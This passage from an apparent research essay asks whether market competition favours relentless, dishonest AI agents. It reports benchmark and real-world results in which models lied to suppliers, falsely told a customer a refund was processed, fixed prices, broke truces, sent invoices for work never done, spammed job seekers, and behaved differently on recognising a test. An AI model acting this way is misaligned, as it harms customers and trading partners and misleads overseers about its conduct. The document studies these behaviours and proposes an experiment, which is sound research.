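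More lying didn't reliably win more contracts, either. In the longer debates that agents held before any rewriting, permission to deceive increased the number of false claims in all seven pairings of models, but the reported win rate fell in six of them and didn't change in the seventh. Qwen's rewritten instructions may have made its lies more convincing or just made it better at writing bids. The client also never found out whether the winner could do the work, so the results apply best to one-off deals in which the buyer can't check quality.

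Training can build the same kind of adaptation into a model's weights, which every copy then inherits. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained small language models to write messages that simulated audiences preferred. The models became more persuasive, but also more harmful:

| Audience | Gain | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
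| Voters | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media users | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

This happened even when the instructions told the models to stay truthful. If 6.3 per cent more sales meant 6.3 per cent faster growth in each generation, the trained sellers would go from 1 to 99 per cent of the market in about 150 generations. But the deception may not have caused the extra sales. El and Zou compared models before and after training, and the training could have improved the writing while also making it less truthful. If so, a seller could keep much of the gain without lying.

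Adaptation can also lead competitors to cooperate at their customers' expense. Pilgrim and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Yingtao Tian in which a language model wrote strategic guidance for two sellers, and the sellers used it to coordinate their prices.

### A year with a vending machine

The best-known business tests come from Andon Labs, a company in San Francisco. Its *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which an agent gets $500 and a vending machine and has one year to make money. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with customers who want refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and even good ones can go out of business. The agent is told that profit is its primary goal and that only the final bank balance counts. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can trade with each other or make agreements.

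Neither version includes inheritance, because a high balance doesn't lead to any copies of the agent. Both can show which behavior makes money, but not whether that behavior spreads.

Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat the previous record of $5,478.16 with an average balance of $8,017.59. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, the model did so partly by deceiving suppliers about its purchase history, trying to coordinate prices with competitors, and telling a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't. Later models earned more, but they didn't become steadily more or less honest. In the table, balances are averages from the solo test, and cartels are price agreements between agents in the Arena or other multi-agent games.

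| Model | Solo balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Deceived suppliers and a customer, tried to fix prices |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceived suppliers, denied refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | under $7,343 | Joined fewer cartels, no deception found |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, joined or proposed cartels in every Arena game |
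| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

At first, the results seemed to show that honesty reduces earnings. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned much less. It still fixed prices sometimes, but the lab found none of the deception or attempts to gain power over rivals that it had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

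However, most of the drop in earnings seems to have come from a loss of skill rather than from refusing to lie. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high, often left its machine mostly empty, and kept charging more for Coke than its rivals did even after sales had stopped. It also used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 at the same setting, so it had to compress its memory more than twice as often. When the lab reduced its reasoning, Opus 4.8 did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

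Opus 4.8's restraint may not have been a side constraint either. When it declined to do something unethical, the reason seemed to be what would happen if someone objected. In one case it wrote that colluding was risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote about ethics and integrity. If Opus 4.8 was only avoiding consequences, it resembles Hendrycks's agents that only try not to get caught.

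GPT-6 Astra is the clearest counterexample to the idea that dishonest agents win. It earned 39 per cent more than the previous leader, Opus 5. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Astra never lied, and that earlier GPT models had been the lab's example of good results without misconduct. The lab counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. This rule is sensible because models often misremember prices, but it could miss some lies.

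By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had passed Astra to lead with $16,484, according to 新智元's Chinese news item *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Its lead of $970 is smaller than the $1,074 margin the leaderboard lists for Astra's average, so the two are too close to rank with confidence.

### Did dishonesty make the difference?

Lies helped in some deals. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. It told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the invented price, which cut the cost of each soda by 26 per cent. But an honest agent can also ask for $1.00, and Astra evidently got good enough prices without inventing quotes.

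To measure how dishonesty affects earnings, we would need to compare equally skilled agents. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol come from the same developer and generation, and the honest one, Astra, earned about $1,090 more. But Andon Labs puts the cost of running a simulated year at $810 with Astra and $104 with Sol, which reduces Astra's lead to about $380.

An owner with one vending machine should still choose Astra. But an owner with many locations and only $810 for computing could run seven copies of Sol, which would together earn about $101,000 if each earned the average. Where computing power is scarcer than customers, Sol could therefore spread much faster because it is cheap to run. Its lying would spread with it, much as wrong answers spread in the token market.

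In July, Opus 5 played in the Arena against GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 recognized that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements. It also paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six games.

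However, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Vending Times (2026) gave Opus 5's result in these games as $11,182, but that was its average in a test without rivals.

In April, too, GPT-5.5 earned about 31 per cent less than Opus 4.7 in the solo test but beat it in the Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-5.5 used clean tactics. In both cases, the model with less reported misconduct did worse alone and better against rivals. We would expect this if agents gain from keeping their promises once others can respond to what they do.

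But the evidence for that explanation is thin. Each result comes from a small number of games, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not always act in good faith, since it suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. The agents in the July games also used human names that hid which model each one was, so a model that relied on being trusted had to build its reputation again in every game.

In September, by contrast, GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games that Andon Labs ran between it, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. All three models had deceived suppliers. Sol averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok. None of the three colluded, so cartels can't explain Sol's lead. Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times and rejected it each time. However, four games is a small sample, and a model with a one in three chance of winning each game would win at least three of them about 11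 per cent of the time.

Opus 5.5's behavior is a good example of values that vary with context. It refused to conspire with rivals but lied to suppliers and denied customers refunds. A test for collusion alone would have made it look scrupulous. We can't tell from its choices whether it had several values or had one goal and avoided collusion only because of the legal risk.

### Real businesses

In real markets, unscrupulous agents have so far mostly failed. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven models each got $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it switched to sending strangers invoices for over $12,000 of work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from a job-seekers' forum and sent them so much spam that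 someone complained publicly. Another model, Muse, was inactive for more than 40 of the 72 hours.

The seven businesses had no revenue, and the test cost nearly $3,200, mostly for computing. The test shows that agents can be ruthless without being competitive. It doesn't show that fraud is never profitable, because the researchers canceled the invoices before anyone could be fooled into paying one. But some of the resistance came from outside the test. The email providers and the annoyed job seeker reacted within three days, whereas Opus 5.5's supplier in the simulation had matched the fake quote.

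In December 2026, Andon Labs ran a test with stricter rules. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The models had bank accounts and payment systems, and could create other agents to help them. They couldn't contact strangers to make sales, and they had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours.

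All 15 businesses lost money. From the individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the averages are:

| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It had calculated that doing nothing would give the highest profit, a conclusion the lab attributed more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). An owner who copied the winner would have produced more agents that were reluctant to do business. As in the token market, the agent that spent least looked best over a short period. An owner who expected the businesses to run for years might reasonably prefer Claude, which at least found customers.

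Five businesses per model are also too few to say much about the models. One Claude business, which sold printed funeral programs, lost $503, about half of Claude's total loss.

### Why these tests say little about single goals

Agents in these business tests maximize profit because their instructions tell them to. An agent that keeps expanding after it has made $10,000 may just be following orders, so we can't conclude that it would do the same if its owner asked it to run a small, pleasant shop. The tests still provide evidence about side constraints, because an agent that really refuses to lie should refuse even when ordered to maximize its balance, as Astra apparently did. They are also realistic, because many owners will give agents similar orders.

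Another problem is that models may recognize that they are in a simulation. If they treat it as a game, their lies may reveal little about how they would behave elsewhere, like a bluff at poker. Opus 4.8 often knew that it was in a simulation. It once decided that coordinating prices was acceptable because the simulation allowed agents to message each other. Another time, it wondered what punishment the designers might have built in.

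Claude Fable 5.2 went further and remembered the paper that describes the test, including how the simulation calculates demand, 新智元 reports. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and a customer's complaint as part of the exam. It placed only small orders, so it couldn't get wholesale prices and paid about 40 per cent more than it needed to. It finished twelfth with $9,628. The lab thought the model's risk aversion explained only part of this result. In contrast, an earlier version, Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the lab's other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. If a model's suspicion of a test affects its behavior, a change between versions could reflect its beliefs about the test as well as its values.

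The tests also use "coherence" in a different sense from the selection argument. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says the benchmark measures an agent's ability to stay coherent and run a business profitably over very long periods. Coherence here roughly means that the agent keeps track of what it is doing. Opus 4.8 was incoherent in this sense when it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept overlapping notes with names such as biz_state and BUSINESS_STATE. An agent could be coherent or incoherent in this sense whether it had a single goal or a dozen unrelated values.

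Andon Labs found that the top models on its leaderboard tended to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and to get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. This supports the idea that competition rewards persistence at a task, but it doesn't show that the winners have one consistent ranking of outcomes or that they would never be satisfied. None of the competitive experiments checks for either. Mazeika and colleagues did look for consistent rankings, but their models weren't competing.

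### An experiment on coherence and relentlessness

A better experiment would vary coherence and relentlessness separately while keeping skill constant. All the agents could use the same base model, with a prompt giving each agent one of four characters. Each agent would run a small shop and switch between buying stock, selling it and handling complaints.

| | Restrained | Relentless |
|---|---|---|
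| Same priorities in every role | Weighs money against customers' satisfaction at one fixed rate, never lies, and stops expanding at a target | Uses one fixed rate, with no rule against lying and no target |
| Different priorities in each role | Uses a different rate in each role, never lies, and stops expanding at a target | Uses a different rate in each role, with no rule against lying and no target |

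Before the competition, the researchers would test all four types on problems where these differences shouldn't matter, such as predicting next week's demand. If one type did better, they would adjust the prompts until the scores matched. They would also need a new simulation that the models hadn't read about.

Selection could then work as it did for Pilgrim and colleagues. Shops that went bankrupt would close, and profitable ones would pay for new shops with slightly varied prompts. In a neutral condition, the researchers would replace shops at random. The prompts might drift from the four original characters, so every few generations the researchers should test copies of the survivors outside the market. They could offer each copy the same trade-off in all three roles to see whether it used the same rate. They could also give it a safe opportunity to lie and a chance to stop when it had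 reached a reasonable target.

The market should vary too. In one version, nobody would check what agents say. In another, customers and suppliers would learn about lies and could refuse to deal with the liar. A third could include occasional bans on every shop in a lineage at once, to test the effect of shared risk. Each version should run twice, with relentless agents starting at 5 per cent of the population in one run and 95 per cent in the other, because their advantage may depend on how common they are.

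If the selection argument is right, agents that are both consistent and relentless should gain on the other three types from either starting point and in most versions of the market. If competition only weakens side constraints, relentless agents should spread whether or not their priorities are consistent. If Millidge and others are right about cooperation, restrained agents should do well wherever suppliers can recognize and avoid liars. Consistent but restrained agents might also win. Competition would then favor consistency without producing the maximizers people worry about.

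The experiment would need a fairly large population. Even among 200 agents, chance would obscure any advantage below about 0.5 per cent, and among 20 it would obscure much larger ones. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment had 15,000 agent-rounds across its three conditions. If each were a full year of Vending-Bench with GPT-6 Sol, the computing would cost about $1.6 million. Simulating a month instead, at a twelfth of the price, would cost $130,000 for populations of 20 or $1.3 million for populations of 200. Testing several markets would multiply the cost, so researchers would probably begin with a simpler shop and a cheaper model.

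Such an experiment would show whether these traits spread once they exist, but not how often training produces them. It could also measure the effect of human selection. In one version, reviewers would read some of the shops' records after each generation and retrain the agents whose conduct they objected to. The researchers could then see whether the reviewers find enough relentless agents to stop their spread, and whether the agents they miss have learned to look restrained.
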